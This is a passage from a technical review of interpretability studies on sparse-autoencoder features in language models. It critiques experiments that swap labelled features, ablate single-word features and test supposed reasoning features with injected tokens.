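| US states | 72.8% | +6.15 | 0.7% | −1.23 | 4.2% | −1.92 |
| Books | 77.8% | +10.38 | 0.0% | +0.19 | 4.4% | +1.57 |
| Products | 41.7% | +5.42 | 7.6% | +1.17 | 1.1% | +0.63 |
| Paintings | 18.9% | +3.45 | 1.1% | +1.27 | 7.1% | +0.16 |

The labelled features do much better than both controls for states, books and products. Birardi and Paulo also counted the pairs on which only one method succeeded. In the comparison with the influence-matched control, only the labelled features succeeded on 1,686 pairs for states, 66 for books and 44 for products, while only the control succeeded on 5 pairs for states and none for books or products.

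For paintings, the count was 8 to 3, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23). The influence-matched control also covered only 56 of the 90 pairs, and the labelled hit rate on those 56 was 16.1%. The control for products seems to have left out some pairs too. Its hit rate of 1.1% is one pair in 90 and can't come from 132 pairs, and the appendix gives a labelled hit rate of 50.0% for this comparison instead of 41.7%. This doesn't threaten the result for products, because the difference between the labelled and control hit rates is so large.

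Birardi and Paulo suggest several reasons for the poor result on paintings. First names such as "Claude" and "Pablo" have many associations unrelated to art, so features for them are not very specific. The supernodes for the painter and the first name also overlap. In these graphs, 17% of the nodes are error nodes, so swaps can't change as much of the computation.

### How much the choice of settings adds

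The labelled features had more chances to succeed than the controls. For each pair, the software tried all seven combinations of the three fields (one, two or all three at a time) and kept the best result. For the random control, it kept the best of three draws, and for the influence-matched control, it tried only one set of features. The search for a better multiplier was available to the labelled features and the controls alike.

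The appendices contain enough detail to separate the effect of the labels from the effect of these extra attempts:

| Domain | Random, one draw | All three fields | Best fixed fields for the domain | Best fields and multiplier for each pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US states | 4.6% | 31.4% | 43.6% | 72.8% |
| Books | 0.0% | 6.7% | 66.7% | 77.8% |
| Products | 0.5% | 23.5% | 34.1% | 41.7% |
| Paintings | 0.0% | 4.4% | 6.7% | 18.9% |

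The first three columns of results use the default multipliers. Much of the 72.8% hit rate for states comes from choosing settings separately for each pair. A researcher who chose the state and capital fields in advance could expect a hit rate closer to 44%. For books, the hit rate barely depends on per-pair choices but depends heavily on leaving out the character field.

Extra attempts can't explain the whole advantage. If each random draw had a 4.6% chance of success, at least one of seven independent draws would succeed for about 28% of the state pairs, far below 72.8%. The random figures for states contain an error, because the best of three draws can't have a lower hit rate (0.7%) than the average draw (4.6%).

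The controls have another limitation, which is harder to correct with arithmetic. The random control excludes features related to the entities, so it mainly shows that entity-related features matter more than unrelated ones. The influence-matched control includes entity-related features, but it also includes features that the model would use for any prompt about capitals. Features with the same name in both the Dallas and Oakland graphs account for about half of the total influence. Amplifying these shared features should do little to make "Sacramento" more likely than "Austin". A more demanding control would select influential features that appear in the target's graph but not the source's, regardless of their names. Birardi and Paulo don't report one, so part of the labels' success may come from picking out whatever differs between two graphs.

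Node influence also did badly when they tested how many features a swap needs. They tried to redirect the answers for six products to Facebook's founder by amplifying the 1, 3, 5 or 10 Facebook features with the highest node influence, at multipliers from 20 to 200, and none of these swaps worked. On a prompt about Alibaba, amplifying only the most influential feature produced text about Alibaba's founder, while amplifying all 67 labelled features produced "Mark Zuckerberg".

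### Human labels and an unfair control

Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring model features, has a human-annotated graph for the Dallas prompt. The graph groups 22 features into five supernodes, while the automatic method groups 458 features into eight. Birardi and Paulo used both sets of labels to redirect the other 49 states' answers to "Austin".

A source state counts as a success if any combination of fields works. The automatic labels succeeded for 40 of the 49 states and the human labels for 38, a difference too small to show that either is better. Individual attempts succeeded 30.1% of the time with the automatic labels and 26.2% with the human labels.

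Attempts using the human labels amplified an average of 4 features, compared with 96.5 for the automatic labels, and their typical successful multiplier was about half as large. Many features in the automatic groups may therefore be unnecessary. But the experiment tests only the labels on the Dallas side, because the software used automatic labels to suppress the source state in every case.

When Birardi and Paulo shuffled the names among the 22 human-annotated features, the swap failed for all 49 states. This is some of the better evidence for the names, because the shuffle changed only which name went with which feature.

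As a control, they also tested the most influential features in the Dallas graph, but their first attempt was unfair. The features kept the names that probe prompting had given them, and the software used those names to try different combinations of fields. It could therefore select the "Texas" and "Austin" features from the influential set and leave out the rest, just as it did for the labelled method. The top 21, 100 and 200 features succeeded for 63%, 69% and 82% of the source states, so node influence seemed to work nearly as well as labels.

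In the corrected version, the software amplified each set as a whole, without using any names. The success rates fell to 6%, 12% and 2%. The top 200 did worse than the top 100, probably because amplifying so many features disrupts the model.

The original control used the labels it was supposed to do without. The correction removed those labels, but it also removed the repeated attempts with different combinations of fields, so the drop of 57 to 80 percentage points reflects both changes. The failed control still shows that influential features can redirect the answer quite well once someone has picked out the ones with the right names.

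### Suppressing an answer is easier than replacing it

A simpler test would be to suppress the "Austin" features and see whether the model stops answering "Austin". The random control shows why this would be poor evidence for the label:

| Domain | Original answer disappears: labelled | Original answer disappears: random | Target answer appears: labelled | Target answer appears: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
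| US states | 92.8% | 83.4% | 31.4% | 4.6% |
| Books | 64.4% | 88.1% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| Products | 64.4% | 87.4% | 23.5% | 0.5% |
| Paintings | 37.8% | 74.4% | 4.4% | 0.0% |

These figures are for the default swap with all three fields. Random features removed the original answer more often than labelled features did in three of the four domains. Someone who looked only at whether the original answer disappeared would conclude that the random features were better labelled.

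Any sufficiently large disturbance can stop a model from giving a particular answer. To produce "Lansing", however, an intervention has to raise that answer above all the others, which requires features that carry information about Lansing or Michigan. For states, the default swap removed the original answer without producing the target in 63.3% of pairs.

Birardi and Paulo attribute the high suppression rates to the negative multipliers, which can damage a circuit whatever the features represent. But each swap also amplifies features twentyfold, which may displace the original answer in many cases. Running the suppression without the amplification would separate these explanations. The figures also don't apply directly to ordinary ablation, which disturbs the model much less.

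A more refined measure can fail in a similar way. For states, Birardi and Paulo looked at swaps that lowered the logits of both the original and target answers at the first generated token. The target's logit later rose above its original level in 92% of these cases with labelled features, compared with 29% with random features. The gap nearly disappeared for books, where the figures were 92% and 89%, so they stopped using this as a main measure.

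### Input, intermediate and answer features

The results for separate fields come closest to the question of whether features detect content or drive output. Here the software swapped one field at a time with the default multipliers:

| Domain | Input | Intermediate | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| US states | 8.3% | 24.1% | 19.8% |
| Books | 8.9% | 63.3% | 10.0% |
| Products | 0.8% | 9.1% | 16.7% |
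| Paintings | 3.3% | 1.1% | 6.7% |
| Average in the paper's summary | 4.8% | 28.5% | 24.7% |
| Average of the four rows above | 5.3% | 24.4% | 13.3% |

According to the paper's summary, features for the entity in the prompt redirected 4.8% of answers by themselves, compared with 28.5% for the intermediate concept and 24.7% for the answer. Birardi and Paulo describe these figures as equally weighted averages across the four domains, but the figures don't match the domain results. The biggest discrepancy is for the answer features, whose average should be 13.3%.

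The input field comes last with or without books. The intermediate field ranks above the answer field only when books are included, because swapping the features for the book worked 63.3% of the time. Without books, the average is about 11% for the intermediate field and 14% for the answer field.

Adding the input field to a swap can also lower the hit rate. For books, swapping the book and author fields together gave a hit rate of 66.7%, and adding the character reduced it to about 6%. For states, adding the city to a swap of the state and capital reduced it from 43.6% to about 31%. Birardi and Paulo call this effect "less is more". Their explanation is that input features encode what the model reads, whereas intermediate and answer features encode what it should produce.

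That explanation fits the general pattern, but a field groups features by topic, so it may contain features with different roles. The Dallas graph has both a "Texas" supernode, which the rules classify as detecting content, and a "Say (Texas)" supernode, classified as promoting output. Swapping the state field tests both together. Texas appears in neither the prompt nor the correct answer, so a successful swap shows that the model uses information about the state to find the capital, but not that the features promote a particular next word.

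*LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* gives better evidence that the intermediate concept matters in ordinary computation. It describes a test of the same kind of feature group in Gemma-2-2B, at much lower strengths, on 100 questions about the capitals of states and countries. Setting the group's activations to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling them raised it, including on questions the model had originally got wrong.

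The low hit rate for input features doesn't mean they have no effect on the output. When Lindsey and colleagues inhibited the "Dallas" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the "Texas" features became less active and the model named other states' capitals. In Birardi and Paulo's swaps, the original city is still in the prompt, so the model can read it again even after the software has suppressed the city's features. Strongly amplifying a city's features may also make the model write the city's name. When the target was Oklahoma and the multiplier was 20, the model typically wrote "Tulsa", the city in the target's prompt, instead of the correct "Oklahoma City".

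### Names and roles

The swaps give fairly strong evidence that many of the groups carry information about the entities in their names. This evidence applies to whole groups, and the human labels for Dallas suggest that a few features may produce most of a large group's effect. The names can also be slightly wrong in ways that affect the output. One attempt to redirect Vermont to Kansas made the model name Hutchinson, a city in Kansas, instead of the capital, Topeka. In a swap from Windows to Oculus, a maker of virtual-reality headsets, the software changed only the company field. The model then gave "Rift", the name of an Oculus headset, a probability of about 55%, while the probability of the founder's name, Palmer Luckey, stayed near zero. The "company" features therefore seem to have represented the product.

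None of the results directly compares Say-X features with semantic features. The software chose features by field, not by role, and the successful examples mix both types. The swap to Detroit used both "Michigan" and "Say (Lansing)", and the swap to Katniss Everdeen combined "Say (Suzanne)" with features for *The Hunger Games*. The role labels have therefore been tested less than the names. The swap to Detroit could still succeed if all the features in "Say (Lansing)" detected that a sentence was about Michigan and later layers used this information to choose the capital.

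Testing the roles would require splitting each field. Researchers could amplify only the Say-X features for Lansing, then only the semantic ones, using equal numbers of features from similar layers. Checking which tokens each group's decoder vectors promote would help show whether the Say-X features favour "Lansing" directly.

Some experiments with other labels separate the roles. When Lindsey and colleagues inhibited "capital" features, the "say a capital" features became less active, while the "Texas" features hardly changed. When they inhibited the "say a capital" features, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital. These results support the distinction between features that represent a concept and features that use it to shape the answer, but they come from only one prompt and rely on labels that people assigned after examining the features.

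Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, obtained similar results with ordinary MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. They picked 23 neurons with meaningful descriptions from 257 that had a large estimated effect on the answer about Dallas, and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". They multiplied the activations in each group by a factor between −4 and 4. Scaling any group except "state" could change the model's top answer. Suppressing "Texas", for example, made the model answer with the capitals of other states.

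They also studied one "say a capital" neuron on 50 questions about state capitals. According to an automatic description, it responds to the word "is" in connection with state capitals, which is the kind of activation pattern the Say-X rule looks for. Varying its activation between zero and twice the original value could change the top answer from the capital to the state on most of the questions. The neuron therefore controls whether the model names a capital or a state, but probe prompting would probably have named it after one particular capital, as in "Say (Austin)".

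## What happens when single-word features are deleted

Some features fire on one word and almost nothing else, so they are among the clearest detectors of content in a language model. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether such features also affect the output. They searched 3.9 million SAE features in six models: GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B, Gemma-3-1B, Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1-8B, a reasoning model built on Llama. They then deleted more than 20,000 features, one at a time.

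### Finding features that fire on one word

Peak consistency depends on where a feature peaks within a prompt. Cho and colleagues instead take the 20 tokens that activate a feature most strongly, and measure how far the first is ahead of the second:

gap ratio = (v₁ − v₂) / v₁

Here v₁ and v₂ are the two highest activations. Lexical purity is the share of the 20 places taken by a single word, counting capitalised and inflected forms as the same word. A single-token feature needs a gap ratio of at least 0.3, a purity of at least 0.6, and a complete word as its top token. A complete word must begin at a word boundary, usually a space, which rules out fragments such as the "ole" in "Carole".

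A made-up feature has only five top tokens: "river" at 10, "River" at 6, "rivers" at 5, "lake" at 4 and "stream" at 4. Its gap ratio is (10 − 6)/10 = 0.4 and its purity is 3/5 = 0.6, so it passes. If "River" were at 9 instead, the gap ratio would be 0.1 and the feature would fail, even though it would be just as specific to the word.

In GPT-2 small, 364 features pass all three conditions, which is about 0.12% of the features across all 12 layers. Of those 364, 91% are in layer 0. Cho and colleagues report a prevalence of 1.48% because they divide the count from all 12 layers by the number of features in one layer.

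They also call the gap threshold of 0.3 conservative because the 99th percentile for random activation profiles is 0.77. That percentile shows the opposite, since a strict threshold would be higher than most random profiles reach, and 0.3 is well within their range. The complete-word rule is much more selective, since 4,227 features pass without it. Neuronpedia's automatic labels are better evidence for the method, because they contain the feature's top word for 64% of single-token features and 8% of the others.

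### Choosing features by what they write

Almost no features in LlamaScope, the set of SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, meet these criteria for single-token features. Cho and colleagues think this is because LlamaScope's makers changed the activation rule after training. The deletion tests therefore use a second method, decoder alignment, which needs no activation data.

The method computes the cosine similarity between a feature's decoder vector and every token's row in the model's embedding matrix. The most similar token becomes the feature's target word. The gap ratio now compares the two highest cosines, so cosines of 0.6 for "river" and 0.3 for the runner-up give a gap ratio of 0.5. To qualify, a feature needs a gap ratio in the top 1% for its layer and a highest cosine above 0.2, regardless of its purity.

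Because of the 1% rule, we can learn little about an SAE from the number of its features that qualify. Cho and colleagues compared SAE designs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, and in most of them between 0.92% and 0.99% of features were single-token. They take this as a sign that the activation rule hardly matters there, but the method could not have found more than 1% in any of the designs.

A bigger problem is that decoder alignment selects features by what they write rather than by what makes them fire. Gemma uses a single matrix for embedding and unembedding, so decoder alignment there, like the logit lens, can't distinguish a feature that detects "hair" from one that promotes "hair". GPT-2 also uses a single matrix, while Llama 3 has two separate ones, according to *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026).

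One of Cho and colleagues' own examples, a feature in layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B, seems to promote its target word, "al", rather than detect it. Neuronpedia labels the feature "the word et". It apparently fires on "et" and promotes the "al" of "et al.", which makes it a Say-X feature.

For LlamaScope, Cho and colleagues checked that all 2,872 selected features fire on their target word at least once in 4,096 passages. This is a weak check for features that are supposed to fire on only one word. The deletion tests probably include both detectors and output features.

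### Deleting a feature

Cho and colleagues run 4,096 passages of web text, each 128 tokens long, through the model. Where a feature is active, they set its activation to zero and record

Δlogit = logit of the target word after deletion − logit before

They average this over all the positions where the feature is active, and leave out features with fewer than five such positions.

The logits at each position are scores for the next token. Suppose a feature fires on "river" in "the river flooded the town". The test measures how deleting the feature changes the score for a second "river" immediately after the first, which the model was unlikely to write anyway. It does not measure whether "flooded" becomes less likely, or whether the model becomes less likely to mention the river again two sentences later. The test is much more useful for the "al" feature, because it shows whether deleting the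 feature at "et" makes "al" less likely to follow.

*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) describes a test that covers some of these later effects. The test deletes features from layer 15 of a Gemma 2 model at the token where each is most active, and compares the predictions that follow. This separates "direct" features, which affect the immediate prediction, from "pre-cached" ones, which mainly affect later predictions.

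As controls, Cho and colleagues delete other features from the same SAE whose average activation is within a factor of two of the single-token feature's. They measure the effect at the same positions and on the same target word. For each layer, they use a rank-based Mann–Whitney test to check whether deleting single-token features tends to lower the target word's logit more than deleting controls does. Some of the 208 tests would look significant by chance, so they apply a correction that limits the expected share of false positives. After correction, 178 tests are significant.

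The effect is very consistent but usually small. The median logit change is −0.0024 for Gemma-2-2B with Google's SAEs, which lowers the odds of the target word by about 0.2%, and −0.37 for Llama-3.1-8B, which lowers them by about 31%. The effect also varies by word type. Deletion changed the logit by more than 0.1 for 58% of number features, 38% of function-word features, and only 13% of content-noun features.

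The controls are also a weak baseline. Their median effect is close to zero in every model, perhaps because many are inactive at the positions tested or unrelated to the target word. A stricter comparison uses controls whose decoder vectors are about as close to the target word's embedding as those of the single-token features. In five layers of Gemma-2-2B, 315 such controls had a median effect of almost exactly zero, compared with −0.0032 for the single-token features, so alignment with the word alone is not enough to produce the drop.

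The evidence from Llama is weaker because almost no other features there are as closely aligned with the target words. For comparison, Cho and colleagues used the most closely aligned ones they could find in four layers. Deleting these produced 35% to 69% of the average drop for single-token features, even though their alignment was much lower. A good part of the effect in Llama is therefore not specific to single-token features.

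### Necessity, anchoring and recovery

Cho and colleagues use three measures of what a deletion does:

- Necessity is the drop in the target word's logit at the model's output, compared with the controls.
- Anchoring is an effect on later layers. A layer anchors a later one if deleting its single-token features significantly changes the logit-lens reading of their target words there.
- Recovery is the share of features whose target word keeps roughly the same rank in the logit lens at the layer of the deletion. Its average rank afterwards must be no worse than twice its earlier rank, with an allowance for words that were already near the top.

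"Necessity" is too strong a name for the first measure, since the model may still produce the target word where it should after the feature is deleted. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports a test in which GPT-2 has to choose between two names. On prompts where a name was the right answer, deleting a feature for that name lowered the model's preference for it by 0.67 logits on average. But with 15 such features deleted together, the model still chose correctly 98.4% of the time, down from 100%. The paper calls these features contributory rather than necessary, which would also describe most of Cho and colleagues' results better.

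The name "recovery" is also misleading. The logit lens at the same layer reads the residual stream after the deletion but before any later layer has run, so nothing could have repaired the damage. Cho and colleagues interpret high recovery as redundancy, meaning that other features still carry the word. But recovery is also high if the word ranked low to begin with. A word in 20,000th place could fall to 39,000th and still count as recovered.

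| Model | SAEs | Layers with a significant logit drop | Median Δlogit | Layers that anchor at least one later layer | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | GemmaScope | 26 of 26 | −0.0024 | 25 of 26 | 70.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | −0.0050 | 25 of 25 | 68.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | GemmaScope | 42 of 42 | −0.0055 | 41 of 42 | 62.1% |
| Gemma-3-1B | GemmaScope | 9 of 26 | −0.0030 | 24 of 26 | 90.8% |
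| Gemma-3-1B | BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | −0.0270 | 24 of 25 | 68.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LlamaScope | 31 of 32 | −0.3744 | 10 of 32 | 97.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | LlamaScope | 28 of 32 | −0.0031 | 11 of 32 | 95.5% |

(They tested only one layer of GPT-2 small, where recovery was 26.8%.)

The Llama row is odd because its features look the most redundant, yet deleting them has by far the largest median effect on the output. At the last layer, the logit lens gives essentially the model's own output, so a deletion that reliably lowers the output logit should also count as anchoring. But 31 layers pass the necessity test and only 10 pass the anchoring test, so the two tests must differ in strictness or in what they measure.

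### Early and late layers

In the smaller Gemma models, the effect of deleting a feature depends on the layer it is in. This table compares deletions in the first and last quarters of the layers. "Later disturbance" is the total change in logit-lens readings at all layers after the deletion.

| Model and SAEs | Δlogit, early | Δlogit, late | Later disturbance, early | Later disturbance, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
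| Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK | −0.006 | −0.182 | 64,000 | 4,000 |
| Gemma-2-2B, GemmaScope | −0.020 | −0.262 | 29,000 | 4,000 |
| Gemma-3-1B, BatchTopK | −0.070 | −0.229 | 7,000 | 1,000 |
| Gemma-3-1B, GemmaScope | −0.010 | −0.043 | 400 | 100 |

Deleting a late feature lowers the target word's logit 3 to 30 times as much as deleting an early one. Deleting an early feature disturbs the layers that follow 4 to 16 times as much as deleting a late one. Cho and colleagues conclude that late features shape the output directly, while early ones support the computation in later layers.

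The first half of this is plausible, since few layers separate a late feature from the output. However, the way the features were selected may exaggerate the trend. If decoder alignment picks mostly detectors in early layers and more features like the "al" one in late layers, the logit drop would grow with depth because the test compares different kinds of feature at different depths.

Later layers can also offset an early deletion. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied how four models classify statements as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the judgement, and many other components counteracted them. When the researchers weakened the main neurons' signal, the other components counteracted it less, and under a strong enough intervention they began to reinforce it. If something similar happens with single-token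 features, it could mask the effects of early deletions more than those of late ones.

The figures for later disturbance are harder to interpret because they are totals across all later layers. In a 26-layer model, a layer in the first quarter has about 22 later layers on average, and one in the last quarter has about 3. If a deletion did the same damage to every later layer, the early total would be about seven times the late one. Only the first row of the table is clearly above that ratio. The logit-lens readings are also less trustworthy near the start of the model, as *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) points out.

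The larger models don't follow the pattern as closely. In Gemma-2-9B, the average change in logit is −0.23 at layer 1, shrinks to −0.006 at layer 8 and reaches −0.62 at layer 39. In Llama-3.1-8B, the largest drop is −1.83 at layer 1, compared with −0.11 at layer 30.

### The same word in different SAEs

Cho and colleagues claim that a feature's causal role depends on the family of SAEs it comes from. Recovery is 62–71% for GemmaScope on the two Gemma-2 models, but 96–98% for LlamaScope.

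The families differ in how they decide which features stay active. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) uses JumpReLU, which gives each feature its own threshold and sets activations below it to zero. TopK instead keeps the *k* most active features at each token. BatchTopK, from *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), applies the limit to a batch of tokens as a whole. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu et al., 2024) uses SAEs trained with TopK and then converted to a JumpReLU-style threshold.

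Cho and colleagues say in their abstract that the families differ "on the same base model", but they tested LlamaScope only on Llama-based models and the other families only on Gemma and GPT-2. The contrast could therefore come from the models. One possible reason is that Llama has separate embedding and unembedding matrices. Cho and colleagues select features whose decoder vectors match a word in the embedding matrix, then check for recovery of that word through the unembedding matrix. In Gemma these are the same matrix, so deleting the feature directly lowers the word's logit-lens score. In Llama the deletion may barely affect that score, even if later layers use the feature heavily. This would also explain how the Llama features can seem redundant and still have a large effect on the output. Cho and colleagues did not test this explanation.

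It can't account for Gemma-3-1B, where recovery is 90.8% with GemmaScope and 68.4% with BatchTopK. But Google's SAEs for Gemma 3 come from a second release, which was trained differently. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) added a penalty that steers the number of active features towards a target, and another for features that fire too often. Either change might matter, and the name "GemmaScope" doesn't distinguish the two releases.

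Two comparisons within Gemma models provide better evidence about the SAEs themselves. In the first, Cho and colleagues found 627 cases where GemmaScope and BatchTopK had features for the same word in the same layer. Deleting the BatchTopK feature changed the word's rank by an average of 278 places, compared with 196 for the GemmaScope feature, and disturbed later layers nearly twice as much. Recovery was almost identical, at 67.5% and 65.6%.

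The second comparison was meant to isolate the activation rule. It used TopK and JumpReLU SAEs from the same community developer, both with about 18,000 features for layer 1 of Gemma-2-2B. Over 142 matched words, JumpReLU features had a larger effect on rank than TopK features (311 places versus 200). GemmaScope also uses JumpReLU, so if this rule explained its weaker effects in the first comparison, JumpReLU should have been weaker here too. Cho and colleagues conclude that the difference in the first comparison comes from some other part of the training recipe.

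The reversal is tentative because the second comparison covers a single early layer and TopK is not quite the same rule as BatchTopK. Which rule looks stronger can also depend on the measure and the value of *k*. When Cho and colleagues measured logits instead of ranks in the same set of community SAEs, without restricting the test to matched words, the average change was −0.152 for TopK with *k* = 25 and about −0.04 for JumpReLU. With *k* = 100, the TopK figure shrank to −0.036.

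This leaves several possible causes, including the training data, the number of features and how many are active at once. Cho and colleagues also suggest the length of the decoder vectors, which Lieberum and colleagues fixed at 1 during training. Length could matter only by influencing which features the SAE learns, because it can't change the effect of a deletion by itself. Doubling a decoder vector and halving the feature's activation leaves the feature's contribution the same. He and colleagues rescaled LlamaScope's decoder vectors in this way after training to give them a length of 1.

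Features matched by their target word may also do different things. Deleting the GemmaScope feature for "al" in layer 22 lowers the word's logit by 0.38, while deleting its BatchTopK counterpart lowers it by 2.72. Neuronpedia labels the first "the word et" and the second "et al. citation abbreviation", so the two SAEs may divide the phrase differently. In Gemma-2-2B, matched features from the two SAE families anchored roughly the same number of later layers in 93% of pairs for code and mathematics, but in only 29% of pairs for function words.

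Deleting similar features from two SAEs can have different effects, even when the SAEs have the same training setup. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, trained SAEs for two image models, changing only the random seed, and paired their features by decoder direction. Li then checked whether deleting each feature in a pair changed the model's output in nearly the same way. It did for 12% to 70% of pairs, depending on the model, layer and SAE size, and for none when Li shuffled the partners. The rates may differ for language models. A check that takes less compute, comparing what the two features add to the activations at their own layer, correctly predicted the result for at least 98.7% of pairs in each setting. Unlike decoder direction alone, this comparison accounts for when and how strongly each feature fires.

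## Testing whether supposed reasoning features only detect words

Deciding what a feature detects is harder when researchers think it represents something abstract, such as doubt or a change of plan. Reasoning models like DeepSeek-R1 work through a problem at length before answering, and often write "Wait" or "Alternatively" when they change course. A feature that is active at these moments might represent the change of course, or it might only respond to the word.

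### Choosing features by their activity near reasoning words

Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, looked for reasoning features in layer 19 of DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, using an SAE with 65,536 features. They compared DeepSeek-R1's reasoning with reference solutions to the same problems, and chose ten expressions that the model uses much more often, including "wait", "hmm", "maybe", "however" and "let me". They then gave every feature a ReasonScore:

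ReasonScore_i = (share near reasoning words) · H_i^0.7 − (share elsewhere)

The first share is the feature's average activation near the ten expressions (from two tokens before an expression to three tokens after it), divided by the sum of these averages for all features. The second share is calculated the same way for the rest of the text. H_i, which runs from 0 to 1, measures how evenly the feature's activation is spread over the ten expressions. If a feature is equally active near two of them and inactive near the other eight, H_i is log 2 / log 10, or about 0.30. Raising this to the power 0.7 gives 0.43, which reduces the feature's first term to 43% of its full value. A feature active near just one expression has an H_i of 0, so it can't score above zero.

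Galichin and colleagues kept the 200 features with the highest scores. After reading examples of where each feature fires and which tokens it promotes, they judged that 46 represent uncertainty, exploration or reflection.

The score rewards activity near particular words, so a high score can't show that a feature represents anything beyond those words. The entropy term excludes a feature that responds only to "wait", but not one that responds to hesitant words in general. The score also doesn't separate input from output roles, because its window includes both a feature that fires just before "Wait", which may promote the word, and one that fires just after, which may detect it.

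Galichin and colleagues also checked whether the features depend on reasoning training. They trained an SAE on the ordinary Llama model and found matches for none of the 46 features. Training the SAE further on reasoning text produced matches for 4%, and switching it to the reasoning model without reasoning text produced none. Making both changes produced matches for 51% or 60%, depending on which came first. This suggests that the features are specific to the reasoning model, but not that they represent reasoning, because a model that has learned to write phrases like "Wait, maybe" far more often could also develop new features for those phrases.

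### Comparing reasoning text with ordinary text

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested candidate features from a more common selection method, which picks features that are more active on reasoning text than on ordinary text. The reasoning text came from s1K-1.1, a set of 1,000 hard mathematics problems with worked reasoning, and from General Inquiry Thinking Chain-of-Thought, which covers many subjects. The ordinary text came from the Pile, a large collection of general writing.

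Each feature's score for a text was its highest activation at any token. The features were ranked by Cohen's d, the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the pooled standard deviation, and the top 100 became candidates. The candidates' average d was between 0.68 and 1.04, depending on the model, layer and dataset. By the usual convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

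The candidate features distinguish the two groups of texts, but the groups also differ in subject, tone and vocabulary. Ma and colleagues cut every text to at most 64 tokens, according to an appendix. If they kept the beginning of each text, many of the reasoning samples would do little more than restate the problem.

The main experiments cover layers 17, 22 and 27 of Gemma-3-4B and Gemma-3-12B, and layer 19 of the DeepSeek model. For the DeepSeek model, Ma and colleagues used Galichin and colleagues' SAE but selected features by Cohen's d instead of ReasonScore. Their results are therefore only indirect evidence about the 46 features that Galichin and colleagues defend.

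### Token concentration and activation entropy

Ma and colleagues use two statistics to describe how much a feature depends on a few tokens. Token concentration is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on its top 30 tokens, ranked by average activation. Normalised activation entropy measures how evenly the activation is spread over all *n* different tokens. In its standard form, it is

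H = −Σ p_t log p_t / log n

where p_t is token t's share of the total activation.

Suppose a feature fires on only four different tokens, and we count the top one instead of the top 30 to keep the arithmetic simple. If "wait" receives 70% of the activation and the other three tokens receive 10% each, the concentration is 0.70 and the entropy is about 0.68. If each token receives 25%, the concentration is 0.25 and the entropy is 1.

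In Gemma-3-4B, features in the middle layers had lower concentration and higher entropy than those in early or late layers. Ma and colleagues found similar trends in the other models and took this as a reason to look for reasoning features in middle-to-late layers. Average concentration among the candidates they selected ranged from 0.40 to 0.71.

Concentration alone doesn't show whether a feature only detects words. A Say-X feature that fires on "is" and "the" to prepare an answer would have high concentration, and a feature that depends on words may have low concentration because it responds to hundreds of them.

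### Inserting trigger words into ordinary text

Token injection tests whether the words that activate a feature most strongly are enough to activate it on their own. For each candidate feature, Ma and colleagues rank the tokens in the reasoning text by the feature's average activation on them. They take three of the top ten and insert them into 500 ordinary texts. For example, they might turn "The museum opens at nine" into "Wait Let So The museum opens at nine". They then compare the feature's highest activation on these texts with its highest activation on 500 ordinary texts without the insertion.

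They repeat this with eight ways of inserting material, such as scattering the tokens through the text, replacing existing words, or adding two- and three-token sequences. The method with the largest Cohen's d determines the feature's category:

| Category | Cohen's d | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | 0.8 or more | below 0.01 |
| Partially token-driven | 0.5 to 0.8 | below 0.01 |
| Weakly token-driven | 0.2 to 0.5 | below 0.05 |
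| Context-dependent | below 0.2 | or 0.05 and above |

If the average rises from 3 to 7 and the standard deviation is 5, d is 0.8 and the feature counts as token-driven.

In the main experiments, between 45% and 90% of the candidates were at least weakly token-driven. (The first version of the paper, from January 2026, gave a range of 59% to 94% for a slightly different set of experiments.) The next table separates the large effects from the total:

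| Model and layer | s1K: token-driven | s1K: at least weakly | General Inquiry: token-driven | General Inquiry: at least weakly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B, 17 | 54% | 79% | 47% | 83% |
| Gemma-3-12B, 22 | 23% | 45% | 33% | 56% |
| Gemma-3-12B, 27 | 38% | 75% | 29% | 64% |
| Gemma-3-4B, 17 | 58% | 90% | 46% | 79% |
| Gemma-3-4B, 22 | 63% | 90% | 47% | 78% |
| Gemma-3-4B, 27 | 66% | 89% | 39% | 72% |
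| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, 19 | 46% | 77% | 25% | 59% |

On average, about 44% of the candidates showed a large effect, and those candidates were a majority in only four of the 14 settings. Large effects were rare in the older Gemma-2 models. In Gemma-2-2B, only 1% or 2% of the candidates were token-driven, and about half were context-dependent.

The injection results don't follow token concentration closely. The candidates from layer 17 of Gemma-3-4B on s1K had the lowest average concentration of any main setting, yet 90% of them responded to injected tokens. A feature's activation can be spread over many words even when a few of those words are enough to make it fire.

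Taking the best of eight methods biases d upward, but chance alone would rarely produce a d of 0.2 with 500 texts in each group. The lack of a control with random words is a more serious weakness, because three stray words at the start of a sentence make the text unusual, and some features may respond to that rather than to the particular words.

Even when d is large, a feature can fire less strongly after injection than it does on reasoning text. For layer 22 of Gemma-3-12B on s1K, the mean activation was 417 on ordinary text, 550 after injection and 558 on reasoning text. The medians were 26, 69 and 144, so the typical activation after injection was less than half that on reasoning text.

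### Searching for counterexamples

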